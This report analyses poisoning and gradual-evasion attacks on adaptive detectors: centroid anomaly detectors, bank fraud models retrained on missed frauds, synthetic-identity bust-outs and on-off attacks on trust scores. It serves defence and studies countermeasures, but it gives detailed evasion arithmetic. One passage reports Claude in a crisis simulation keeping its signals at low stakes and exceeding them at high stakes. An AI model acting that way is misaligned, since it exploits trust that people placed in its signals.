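Simulated attacks matched these predictions well. For the most distant exploit, with a critical share of 15.2%, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%. For the closest, with a critical share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The detector almost never learns if the brake is too sensitive, and the attack gets through if the brake is too tolerant, so the researchers settled on a false positive rate of 0.5% as a practical setting.

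How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5.5% or 15.2% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. If honest visitors make ten million requests a day, the most distant exploit would require about 1.8 million more. But the institute's recording contained only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker there would need roughly 840 to 2,600 extra requests a day, less than two a minute. The same detector therefore gives a small site a much weaker guarantee.

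### What the limits take for granted

The proofs assume a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov point out that if the detector learned its own radius, an attacker could poison that too, and that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. An attacker may still be able to influence that decision. If a small shift in the centre causes complaints from honest users, the operator may widen the ball. Widening it by 6% would admit the closest exploit in the web test, even with the centre back in its original place.

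A smaller ball is safer, as Barreno and colleagues note, because each attack point moves the centre a shorter distance. Shrinking the radius in the web test by 10% would raise the critical share from 5.5% to about 15% for the closest exploit, and from 15.2% to about 24% for the most distant. It would also cause more false alarms, since the original radius was chosen to include 99.9% of honest requests.

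Another option is to let the detector learn only from points inside a fixed boundary, even as its centre moves. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) analyses a running average in which every attack point must lie within a set distance of the true average of the honest data. In the centroid detector, by contrast, the boundary moves with the centre, so the attacker can keep pushing the centre further. If the boundary stayed in place, the expected displacement could not exceed ν, and even an attacker who supplied all the data could not move the centre by more than one radius. A target three radii away would be out of reach. But the detector also could not follow honest traffic past the boundary.

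Bose and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to other learning systems. They calculate an upper limit on the average long-run damage from an attacker who watches the system and adapts to every update, then choose the system's settings to balance that limit against ordinary accuracy. In image recognition tests with 1–5% of the data poisoned, three standard attacks did less damage than the limit. The method works for running averages and simple linear classifiers, but they leave neural networks with many layers to future work. It also assumes that the attacker's share is fixed and that honest data do not change.

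Operators retrain their detectors because honest data change, which conflicts with that last assumption. If honest traffic moves towards the target, the limit on the centre's displacement rises by the same distance. An attacker with 5% of the data can expect a displacement of at most 0.053 radii, just short of the 0.058 needed for the closest exploit in the web test. If honest traffic drifts towards that exploit by only 0.01 radii, the attack can succeed, and a careful attacker could wait for such a drift.

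Honest drift can also trip the brake. If traffic changes faster than the centre can follow, false alarms rise and the detector reloads its old safe state, which fits the new traffic even worse. The brake may then trip repeatedly without any attack. To fix this, the operator has to decide that the new traffic is honest, and an attacker hopes to influence that decision.

One way to separate drift from attack is to use two baselines. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this for quantum key distribution, which shares secret keys by sending pulses of light. Its monitor compares recent readings with a fixed baseline, measured when the equipment was first set up, and with a moving baseline drawn from later readings. The moving baseline handles slow, harmless drift well, but a gradual enough attack can evade it. The fixed baseline should eventually catch that attack, although harmless drift makes it less sensitive.

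Checking whether an event fits its surroundings can also help. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests this on two datasets of linked items, one of them from Reddit. A standard detector that did not use the links raised false alarms after 15 and 23 steps of natural drift, yet missed every simulated attack over 50 steps. A detector that used the links raised no alarms during natural drift and caught every attack. As with the linked sensors in a water plant, the attacker had to keep more than one thing consistent.

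Attackers can also target a separate tool for detecting drift. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied such tools alongside the malware classifiers they support. They found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors, so protecting one may not protect the other.

The most important assumption is that the attacker's share of requests has a known limit, because the detector doesn't enforce one. A limit on the average share isn't enough, because honest traffic often falls at night. If an attacker sends 5% of the requests during the day and keeps the same pace when honest traffic drops to a tenth of its daytime level, the attacker's share rises to about 34%. With a window of 1,000, 500 new requests at that share would raise the expected displacement from 0.053 to about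 0.185, enough for every exploit in the web test unless the brake stopped the shift. The operator would therefore need to limit the attacker's share of each batch of training data, for example by learning from fewer night-time requests.

Limiting each account's share of the training data is easier, but it works only if accounts are expensive or the operator can tell which ones have the same owner. Under a 1% cap, an attacker with 16 accounts can still supply 16% of the data, more than any exploit in the web test required.

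## Bank transfer fraud: raising the amount a little at a time

A thief who gets into a customer's bank account may be able to shift the bank's fraud detector despite supplying only a tiny share of the bank's data, which by the reasoning of the last section should make this hard. The bank judges each transfer largely against that customer's own history, and the thief's share of that history can be large. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated thieves who exploit this, and the thieves took large sums even though the bank kept retraining its detector. It is less clear how much the retraining contributed to what they took.

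### How an accepted fraud changes the next decision

The bank receives a few raw facts about each transfer, such as the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the internet connection. The detector compares these with the customer's earlier transfers. It calculates how many transfers the customer made in the past day, week or month, their total, how far the new amount is from the average, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Paladini and colleagues started with 174 such measures and kept the most useful for each detector. Each detector combines its measures into a single score.

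Suppose a bank with a much simpler system flags any transfer more than 50% above the customer's average for the past 30 days. The customer has made four transfers of €400 in that time, so the limit is €600. If a thief sends exactly €600, the average rises to €440 and the limit to €660. If the thief keeps sending the maximum and the customer makes no other transfers that month, the limit reaches about €1,020 after nine fraudulent transfers, and the thief has taken about €7,240.

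Retraining can then loosen the detector. The bank adds recent transfers to its training data and labels them legitimate unless it detected fraud. The thief can't choose the labels, but every missed fraud becomes an example of honest behaviour. In the simulations, the detectors also gave recent transfers more weight, so recent frauds counted for more than old honest transfers.

### Thefts from thirty customers

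The researchers used real transfers from an Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The data included few known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones until frauds made up roughly 1% of each dataset. They trained six detectors on the later data. Logistic regression and a support vector machine weigh the measures in a fairly simple way. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The other two were a neural network and an "active-learning" model, which pairs a random forest with an autoencoder like those in the plant monitors.

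All six caught over 90% of ordinary frauds, but they also flagged 4–9% of harmless transfers, and only 12–21% of their alarms were for actual fraud.

In each simulation, the thief had access to thirty customers' accounts for two months and could watch their transfers and send new ones. The thief first tried each planned fraud on an imitation of the bank's detector and sent only those it accepted. If the bank flagged a transfer, it froze the account and the thief lost access. Otherwise the thief waited for the bank to retrain its detector, then tried larger amounts. The bank retrained every week in some simulations and every two weeks in others.

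A thief with full knowledge of the detector could copy it exactly. One with partial knowledge knew which measures it used and how often it retrained, and one with no knowledge knew neither. The last two trained a substitute detector on the bank's older transfers. A real thief would struggle to get such data, and data from a different bank might produce a worse imitation.

The fully informed thief was never caught and took between €213,026 and €1,029,231. With partial or no knowledge, the thief lost 53% to 91% of the accounts, according to the paper's tables, but still took €41,995 to €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per customer. The median time to detection ranged from about 3 to 16 days, so much of the money probably came from accounts that the bank never flagged.

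The bank's choice of detector affected losses more than the thief's partial knowledge of it. A thief with no knowledge of the detector stole about €55,000 on average when the bank used a random forest and €291,000 when it used a support vector machine. Knowing the measures and the schedule did not consistently help the thief.

The accepted frauds made up only 0.01–0.04% of the bank's transfers, while the attacker in the web test of the centroid detector needed at least 5.5% of the traffic. A cap on each account's share of the training data would therefore do little to stop the thief, who needs to change only one customer's history at a time.

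### Patience paid less than expected

Paladini and colleagues tested three strategies for the thief. The conservative strategy raised amounts slowly, the greedy one raised them fast, and the medium one fell in between. When the detectors were retrained every two weeks, the greedy strategy stole the most money in 13 of the 18 combinations of detector and thief's knowledge. The medium strategy stole the most in four and the conservative strategy in one.

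Going slowly also did not make the thief much harder to catch. When they knew nothing about the detector, the greedy and conservative thieves each lost about 72% of their accounts on average. One likely reason is that the first fraud is the hardest to get through, since nothing in the customer's history resembles it yet. A slow thief must also get that first fraud through, and then collects less afterward. The simulations also ended after two months, which left a slow thief little time to catch up.

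How often the models were retrained made no substantial difference in most tests. The main exception was when a fully informed thief attacked the neural network. The thief took €728,843 to €913,697 when the network was retrained weekly, almost double the amount taken when it was retrained every two weeks.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, found a much larger effect. It simulated attacks on 15 customers over eight weeks, with a thief who could disguise more details of each transfer. A fully informed thief took €5.6 million to €11.3 million from domestic customers when the detectors were retrained weekly, but €1.0 million to €2.7 million when they were retrained every two weeks. Weekly retraining was also worse for seven of the eight detectors when the thief had partial knowledge, but slightly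 better for six of them when the thief had none.

The thief's timetable may explain this pattern. A thief who knew the bank's schedule raised the amounts after each retraining, so weekly retraining allowed about twice as many increases. A thief who didn't know the schedule kept to a weekly timetable whatever the bank did, and the bank's schedule made little difference. Ventura also found that raising the amounts was more profitable than raising the number of transfers.

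These sums are too large to take literally. The highest is at least €750,000 per customer, in a dataset where the average transfer was about €1,780. Few accounts hold that much, and most owners would notice the loss. Paladini and colleagues also assume that only the detector can stop a theft, which means no customer checks a statement and calls the bank. In practice, a complaint would end the theft and correct the label in the training data, although perhaps only after the bank had retrained the detector.

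### How much the retraining adds

An earlier study by the same group, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), trained detectors on data up to January 2015 and attacked them in February without retraining them. The thief again used a substitute model, but sent fixed amounts of €2,500, €10,000 or €15,000. The table compares how often individual frauds got past each detector when the thief knew nothing about it.

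| Detector | Frauds accepted without retraining | Frauds accepted with two-weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 49–62% |
| Active learning | 54–84% | 53–64% |
| XGBoost | 80–87% | 69–70% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 75–83% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 73–79% |

A fixed detector was therefore no safer in these tests. Thieves with full knowledge of the detector also went completely undetected in both studies. Banksealer, which the bank actually used, caught thieves who knew nothing about it on only 6–26% of the attacked accounts, although the researchers could not tune it as they did the other detectors.

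The comparison does not show that retraining helps the bank. Fewer frauds got through in the later study, probably because its detectors flagged far more transfers than those in the earlier study, which flagged only the most suspicious 1%. The total losses are even harder to compare, because the attacks in the earlier study targeted 80 to 320 customers and its totals included money taken from an account after the bank had flagged a fraud there.

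The growth in the thefts is the best evidence that the detector's adaptation matters. In the later study, the amount stolen rose by an average of 21% to 128% a week when the thief had limited knowledge, even as the bank froze accounts. But some of this growth could have happened without any change in the detector, because a thief who starts with modest amounts can raise them for a while before reaching a fixed limit.

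Neither study separated the two effects, which would require running the same growing thefts against a detector that never retrained and a customer history that excluded the thief's transfers. The studies show that a patient thief can profit against an adaptive detector, but much of that profit may come from simply evading detection.

The two kinds of adaptation may also differ in importance. A few dozen mislabelled frauds among hundreds of thousands of transfers may barely change a detector that serves every customer, but they can greatly change one customer's monthly average. That could explain why retraining frequency had little effect in most of the tests by Paladini and colleagues. If so, retraining less often would not help much, and the bank would do better to keep unconfirmed transfers out of the customer's history.

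### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues proposed a defence based on what thieves can't imitate. Thieves can copy a customer's usual amounts and timing, but they have to send the money to a different account and usually give the instruction from a different connection.

At each retraining, the bank picks recent genuine transfers at random and changes details such as the recipient and the connection, but keeps the amount and time. It runs these artificial frauds through a newly trained detector and keeps those the detector wrongly accepts. It then replaces the original transfers in the training data with these frauds, labelled as fraud, and trains the detector again. The detector can then learn to recognise frauds that closely imitate genuine transfers before a thief tries them.

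The table shows the average amount taken from thirty customers across the three strategies, with two-weekly retraining.

| Detector | No knowledge, original | No knowledge, defended | Full knowledge, original | Full knowledge, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
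| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |

When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the defence reduced thefts by 45% to 100% for every model except the active-learning one. With XGBoost, the thief got nothing in four of the six tests. The paper's introduction reports reductions of 31.89% to 95.55% where the defence didn't stop the attack completely, but in the results table the 31.89% is an increase for the active-learning model. That model benefited less overall, and with weekly retraining its losses rose in some tests, by up to 38.7%.

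Against a fully informed thief, who also knew about the defence, the reduction was between 18% and 84%. The thief still went undetected but found fewer frauds that the detector would accept.

The defence works mainly by blocking the first fraud. When the thief had limited knowledge, the median time to detection fell to between two and five days. But if the first fraud got through, later ones could still grow quickly. With the support vector machine, the amount stolen grew by as much as 256% a week in one test, although the total was 68% lower than without the defence. The researchers admit that their artificial frauds imitate the later stages of a theft less well than the early ones.

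This protection also raises more false alarms on honest customers' transfers, an increase of 13.37% to 82.72% depending on the detector. A detector that originally flagged 5,000 of 100,000 harmless transfers would now flag about 5,700 to 9,100. That is a serious drawback for a detector that already raises several false alarms for every correct one.

Two more familiar defences did not help consistently. One screened the training data for unusual transfers, but the thief designed the transfers to look ordinary. The other trained the neural network on inputs with small mathematical distortions, a method developed for images, but those distortions did not resemble the thief's disguises.

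### Making a false history more expensive

A detector can also rely less on whatever is cheap to fake. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, built a system called GAMER that ignores some measures at random. If faking a measure costs the fraudster C and would bring in an extra ΔU when the detector uses it, the system uses that measure with probability:

p = min(1, C/ΔU)

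Suppose faking a measure costs $10 and brings in $40 if the detector relies on it. The system then uses the measure a quarter of the time, so faking it brings in $10 on average, which only covers the cost. If faking costs more than it brings in, the system can always use the measure, because a rational fraudster won't fake it.

Ignoring measures also loses useful information, so GAMER runs a second model that uses all of them. If the two models disagree strongly, the system treats this as a possible disguise and uses the result from the model with the random selection. Otherwise it uses the full model's result. It also flags any transaction that the full model classifies as fraudulent.

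The researchers tested GAMER on real transactions from a large online payment company, including a wave of attacks that doubled the company's loss rate in January 2023. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are real. Over two months, GAMER raised the score from 0.53 to 0.67 with one type of model and from 0.55 to 0.68 with another, a gain of about 24%. The paper's headline gain of 67.5% is an average of daily results.

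After the company deployed GAMER, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. Some attackers moved to other payment platforms, so the public benefited less than the company did.

Tan and colleagues tested disguised transactions, not the gradual corruption of a detector through retraining. Still, their approach gives a price for account history. An account about six months old sold for around $42 and a new one for $21, so a fraudster could buy half a year of history for about $21. That price matters most for accounts opened in order to cheat, because a thief who takes over a genuine account already has its history.

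### When the customer sends the money

The simulations assume that a thief controls the account, for example through malware. The foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, describes malware and remote access as declining methods. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams, in which fraudsters persuade customers to make the payments themselves, reached record levels in 2025.

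Bank transfer fraud can build up slowly. Romance fraud victims make 11 payments on average and lose £7,500, or about £680 per payment, according to figures from the British bank TSB reported by Financial IT (2026). Vixio's *FCA Findings Bolster Case for Wider Liability in Tackling Romance Fraud* describes a case from a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, in which a victim made 403 payments over a year without detection.

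Training on artificial frauds would probably work less well here, because the payments come from the customer's own device and usual connection. That makes the recipient the main warning sign, and after a few payments the recipient looks familiar too.

Asking the customer is not a reliable check either. The FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* says that in 42% of the cases reviewed, victims did not give the true reason for a payment when asked. If the bank treats such an answer as confirmation, the victim has helped it label a fraudulent payment as legitimate.

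None of this proves that the early payments made the banks' detectors more lenient. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* found that most firms had missed warning signs such as sudden increases in payment amounts, so a scammer may not need to raise them gradually.

But the conditions for poisoning are present, because a fraudulent payment can go without the correct label for a long time. According to UK Finance's report, as quoted by Today's Family Lawyer, victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded. If a victim takes only one year, a bank that retrains its model every week will have treated the first payments as legitimate about fifty times.

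## Credit and marketplace accounts that build a good record before they cheat

The thieves in the bank simulations used somebody else's account, and the scam victims sent money from their own. In both cases, a real customer might eventually complain. When the attacker opens the account, there is no other customer to complain. The attacker chooses every transaction in the account's history, and the lender or marketplace sees a good customer until the day of the theft.

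### How an invented person gets credit

In bust-out fraud, a borrower repays reliably until the credit limit is high, then spends the whole limit and vanishes. The borrower is often a synthetic identity, an invented person with some real details, such as a child's Social Security number.

The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes the usual steps. The fraudster applies for a card in the invented name. The lender checks with a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, and the bureau opens a file on the applicant even if the lender says no. The next lender finds that file, which looks like evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender agrees, then makes small purchases and pays them off. Becoming an authorised user on the card of somebody with good credit is quicker, since the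 new name often inherits that cardholder's record. Lenders reward good repayment with higher limits, and the fraudster may wait months or years before using the higher limits.

Such accounts are hard to find because they behave well. The Federal Reserve cites an estimate from the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders write off fewer than 30% of the likely synthetic identities on their books. The rest are paying like ordinary customers, at least for now. In a study by the firm ID Analytics, models built to catch ordinary identity theft missed 85–95% of potential synthetic applicants.

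### Seven thousand invented customers

In February 2013, US prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people with running bust-outs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, the ring created more than 7,000 false identities, obtained over 25,000 credit cards and caused more than $200 million in confirmed losses. That is about $28,600 per identity, spread over three or four cards.

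The ring first created identity documents and a credit file for each person, then improved the file. Its members set up dozens of sham companies, which sent the credit bureaus false credit histories for their supposed owners and employees. Some members sold fake lines of credit to others. Finally, the ring borrowed as much as the improved files allowed and repaid none of it.

The sham companies also had card terminals, so the ring could charge its own cards and collect the money. Several jewellery shops in the Jersey City area put through sham sales for a share of the proceeds. When a payment processor closed a company's account for fraud, the ring started another company.

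Bobkoff, reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, said the fraud lasted at least six years and the ring at first made payments on the cards responsibly. The ring also kept more than 1,800 postal addresses for its invented people, and spent millions of dollars on the addresses and on credit reports. Even if it spent $20 million, that would be less than $3,000 per invented person.

A judge later sentenced the ring's leader, Tahir Lodhi, to 80 months in prison, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. The last two of 22 defendants received sentences of six months and a year in January 2018, according to the department's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud*.

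Much of the good record in this case came from false reports that the bureaus accepted, and only part came from patient good behaviour. A lender that required three years of history instead of one would have delayed a fraudster who really repaid, but the ring could have falsely reported three years.

Nobody knows how much synthetic identities cost in total. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) says that losses passed $35 billion in 2023, a figure from FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform. In the Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud*, a 2025 interview, its payments specialist Mike Timoney described growth from about $8 billion around 2020 to more than $30 billion. But the Federal Reserve's *Expanding the Synthetic Identity Fraud Mitigation Toolkit* put 2020 losses at $20 billion, so some of that growth may come from different ways of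 counting. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives a much lower estimate of $2.94 billion for 2025, but it covers only US losses on unsecured credit.

One cause of the confusion is that lenders often record a bust-out as an ordinary bad debt. No victim complains, and an invented borrower who stops paying looks much like a real one who has lost a job. The wrong label can then end up in training data, as with the undetected transfers in the bank simulations.

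### When cheating pays

For someone who already has a trusted account, cheating once and starting again pays if:

G > K + F

Here G is the one-off gain, K is the identity cost of a replacement account, and F is the honest income the owner gives up until the replacement is equally trusted.

Suppose an established marketplace seller makes $400 a month in honest profit. A new account would cost $600 in fees and staged sales and take six months to reach the same standing. Cheating therefore costs the seller $3,000, including $2,400 in lost profit. It is profitable if the seller can collect $4,000 for nonexistent goods before the marketplace closes the account, but not if the marketplace cuts that to $2,000 by holding some payments until delivery. If the marketplace could keep the seller out permanently, the seller would lose all the account's future profit, which is $24,000 over five years.

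A fraudster who invents a borrower has much less to lose. An honest person who defaults may be unable to get a mortgage later, but the fraudster has no honest use for the identity, so F is close to zero. K is also low. The Federal Reserve puts the price of one person's stolen details, including name, birth date and account numbers, at $30. If upkeep costs $100 a month for two years, K is $2,430. The average loss per synthetic identity in 2016 was $15,000. A fraudster who kept all of that would still profit if five identities in six failed after two full years of upkeep. If complicit shops took half, one success in three would be enough.

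A fraudster can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose the limit has reached $15,000 and the lender has a 2% chance each month of discovering the fraud. Waiting another month means an expected loss of $300 plus $100 in upkeep, so it is worthwhile only if the limit will rise by more than about $400. Lenders that raise limits quickly for good customers give fraudsters a reason to behave well for longer, but they also increase the final loss.

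AI is likely to make upkeep cheaper. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* explains that criminals can use AI to run transactions at many institutions at once, imitate normal spending and adjust whatever sets off an alert. If upkeep fell to $10 a month, K would be $270, and one success in 55 would cover the cost.

Timoney is not overly worried, because AI can also help lenders check whether an identity has the background expected of a real person. A real adult usually has relatives, an old email address and a phone number that has been in use for years. Fraudsters have started inventing parents, but each detail they add raises K. These checks can also exclude honest people. The Federal Reserve warns that judging applicants only by the length of their credit history could unfairly shut out immigrants and people who have recently left prison or poverty.

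### Honest when little is at stake

Credit limits rise with good conduct, so borrowers are most tempted to cheat when the lender is least suspicious. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how to decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain and who can prove reliable only through actions. For example, an adviser may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy has good reason to tell the truth while the stakes are low, so that the listener will believe a lie when the stakes are high.

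This makes good behaviour weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, and starts with a question worth $100. If every enemy would answer truthfully, a true answer leaves the chance at 60%. If half of all enemies would lie to get the $100, a true answer raises it to 75%. The listener learns something from a true answer only if some enemies would have lied. A hundred repaid purchases of $20 are therefore poor evidence of what a borrower will do with $20,000.

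Rating systems that count transactions instead of money make this worse. A seller with 99 honest sales at $5 and one fraudulent sale at $2,000 was honest in 99% of sales, but delivered goods for only 20% of the money buyers paid.

An adversary can also build trust by doing nothing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secret information about a target. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target starts to act more openly.

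*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an AI model playing simulated nuclear crises. Anthropic's Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when stakes were low, but went further than it had signalled when stakes were high. Its opponents could not dismiss its signals, because it had usually followed them before. The pattern alone does not show that Claude planned it from the start.

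### A trust score that falls faster than it rises

A marketplace can try to make a lost reputation slow to regain. In *TrustGuard* (2005), Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu proposed a trust score meant to resist on-off attacks in networks whose members deal with strangers, for example to share files.

The score updates once per interval, such as a week. R is the member's average rating in the current interval, from 0 to 1. H is the member's history, an average of R over the earlier intervals in the memory window. D = R − H is positive if behaviour has improved and negative if it has got worse. The trust value is:

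TV = αR + βH + γD

The weights α and β control how much the present and the past count. The third weight, γ, is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it rises.

Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.8, the memory covers ten intervals, and γ is 0.05 for improvements and 1.0 for declines. A seller with a perfect record has R = 1, H = 1 and D = 0, so trust is 1. If the seller then cheats every buyer for one interval, R = 0, H = 1 and D = −1, and the formula gives 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Trust can't be negative, so it becomes 0. With the γ of 0.2 that Srivatsa and colleagues used for declines in their experiments, trust would fall only to 0.6.

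One honest interval then restores nearly all the lost trust. R is 1 again, H is 0.9 because nine of the last ten intervals were good, and D is 0.1, so trust is 0.2 + 0.72 + 0.005 = 0.925. The large γ no longer applies because behaviour has just improved. It therefore lowers the seller's trust for only one interval, which accomplices could fill with staged purchases.

Srivatsa and colleagues also suggest a harsher way to calculate history, which weights each past interval by 1/R. This is undefined when R is 0, so this example uses 0.01 as the lowest rating. The bad interval then gets a weight of 100 and each good one a weight of 1. H falls to 10/109, or about 0.09, and one honest interval raises trust only to 0.32.

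The table compares these two histories with one that favours recent intervals, each counting 0.7 times as much as the one after it.

| How the history weighs past intervals | Bad interval | 1st good interval | 5th good interval | 10th good interval | 11th good interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 1 |
| Recent ones more | 0 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Bad ones more | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |

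The harsher history penalizes a small lapse only slightly more than a plain average does. If a seller's rating drops to 0.8 for one interval, H is 0.976, compared with 0.98 for the plain average. But after ten good intervals, the bad one no longer counts in any of the three histories.

If buyers avoid sellers with a trust value below 0.8, an attacker can cheat in every fifth interval indefinitely under the plain average. Trust returns to 0.85 after each honest interval. Under the harsher history, the attacker has to wait for the window to clear, so it can cheat only once every 12 intervals. Both figures assume the attacker can still find somebody to trade with while trust is low.

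Srivatsa and colleagues tested the score in a simulated network of 1,024 members. They measured the net good behaviour an attack required, which was the average amount by which the attacker's behaviour was better than its trust value, minus the amount by which it was worse. An attacker who switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units needed almost no net good behaviour under a simpler score without these protections. With TrustGuard, the amounts required for memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. Extending the memory from 10 intervals to 15, which is longer than the attacker's cycle, roughly tripled the amount, although the 15-interval test also gave the past more weight than the 5-interval test.

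An attacker who knows the memory's length can match the cycle to it. Of the four patterns in the simulations, switching at regular times cost the attacker the least. Switching at random times cost 2.28 times as much, mainly because the attacker often kept behaving well after trust was high.

A longer memory is the obvious defense, but it takes more storage and computing. To limit this, TrustGuard keeps recent intervals in detail and averages older ones over increasingly long stretches, so that eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. When the system remembered only the last ten intervals, a member who had cheated for 100 intervals could recover a good reputation in ten. The longer memory prevented this, but it also loses old behavior eventually.

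*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes an on-off attacker who uses two thresholds. The attacker builds trust until it reaches the upper threshold, say 0.9, then deceives people until trust falls below the lower one, say 0.4. A trust value of 0.7 could therefore belong to either phase, so buyers need to know whether trust is rising or falling. TrustGuard adds this information through D.

The score does little against steady, moderate cheating. A seller who always cheats one buyer in five has R = 0.8, H = 0.8 and D = 0, so trust stays at 0.8. That score is accurate, but if buyers accept it, the seller can keep cheating.

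### When the good ratings are false

Marketplace sellers can supply their own references, as the New Jersey ring did. TrustGuard accepts a rating only with proof that the two members agreed to a transaction, which stops people from rating members they never dealt with. But two accomplices can still trade with each other and give each other good ratings.

Srivatsa and colleagues therefore give more weight to raters whose past opinions match the user's. If a user and a rater have dealt with the same sellers and disagreed about most of them, the rater's praise for a new seller counts for little. In the simulations, this worked even when many members colluded. Giving more weight to raters with high trust values failed even when only a few members colluded, because they could first raise each other's trust values.

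A rater can also build credibility with honest ratings before starting to lie. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) found that this is far from the most harmful strategy. The paper measured harm by how much information the ratings gave to a user who reasoned perfectly. Suppose a rater is equally likely to be honest or an attacker who tells the truth five times and then lies five times. If the user knows this plan and can check each rating afterwards, the ten ratings provide nine tenths of the information that honest ones would. Once the sixth rating proves false, the user knows the rater is an attacker and can reverse the rest. The most harmful raters mix truth and lies unpredictably, and lie more often than not from the start.

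Trust-building can still do harm despite this result, because real buyers rarely know the attacker's plan and the measure treats every rating as equally important. If the sixth rating concerns the one expensive purchase, the user learns the truth too late.

### Cheating before the news spreads

Even a perfect formula can use only the reports that have arrived. In a reputation lag attack, the attacker keeps cheating people who have not yet heard about earlier victims. If complaints take five days to appear and a seller can accept 40 orders a day, the seller can cheat 200 buyers before the first bad rating.

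Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, modelled a network in which users pass on news at random times and refuse to deal with anyone whose known record is too bad. If old actions count as much as new ones, attackers always do best by behaving well first, waiting for the good news to spread, and then cheating as much as possible until users refuse to deal with them. More communication between users always hurts the attacker on average.

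Sirur and Muller also proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether an attacker can cheat a given number of times, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weak protection, since a thief can profit without finding the best plan. However, their model assumes that the attacker knows in advance exactly when users will communicate. They knew of no well-reported real case of the attack. In earlier simulations by Kerr and Cohen, it made less profit than other ways of cheating, though Sirur and Muller doubt that those tests isolated the effect of the delay.

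Credit card fraud can closely resemble this, with a payment in place of a rating. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a fraudster who has spent a $20,000 limit and pays it off with a fake cheque. The payment makes $20,000 available again, and the fraudster spends that too before the cheque bounces, then disappears with $40,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Santee Trucking Company Charged in $2 Million Credit Card Scheme* describes a 2025 indictment that alleges the same trick, with losses of more than $2.1 million to two banks. A bank can prevent this by waiting for payments to clear before restoring the limit, but honest customers then have to wait too.

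TrustGuard has a similar weakness because it relies on a trusted third party to settle disputes, and that party may be offline for long periods. An attacker can cheat just after the third party goes offline and remain highly trusted until it returns. In the simulations, a delay equal to 5% of the memory window reduced the attacker's cost by 10%, and a delay of 30% reduced it by 34%. For a marketplace that remembers 90 days, a 5% delay is four and a half days.

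### Telling a mistake from an attack

A marketplace also needs a redemption rule for how members can regain lost trust. Honest sellers have the same problem as the faulty wireless sensors that Chae, DiPippo and Sun studied. A courier strike can ruin an honest seller's ratings for a week, and under TrustGuard's harsher history, the seller's trust would then stay at 0.32 for ten intervals. If buyers avoid the seller during that time, the seller can't earn good ratings from new sales.

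The marketplace could let such sellers return on probation, starting with small sales. But an attacker would also be honest in small sales, for the reason Sobel's model gives, so the probation would do little to distinguish attackers from honest sellers.

A stricter rule could make each recovery take longer than the last. Suppose full trust returns after ten good intervals the first time, and the requirement doubles after each further bad interval. Over 1,000 intervals, an attacker who strikes whenever trust returns gets seven chances, compared with 91 if recovery always takes ten. But the rule would also penalize an honest seller who has one bad interval in every hundred by accident. From the fifth accident on, each new one would come before the seller had recovered from the last, leaving the seller without full trust for the second half of the period.

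The timing of bad intervals is a better clue, because an on-off attacker cheats soon after trust returns, while honest mistakes should not depend on the seller's trust value. If an honest seller has a 5% chance of a bad interval, the chance that three recoveries in a row are each followed immediately by one is 1 in 8,000. An attacker can hide the pattern by waiting a random length of time before cheating again, but TrustGuard's simulations suggest that this more than doubles the attacker's cost. A marketplace with a million sellers would still wrongly flag about 125 honest ones if all of them had gone through three recoveries, so it would need other evidence too.

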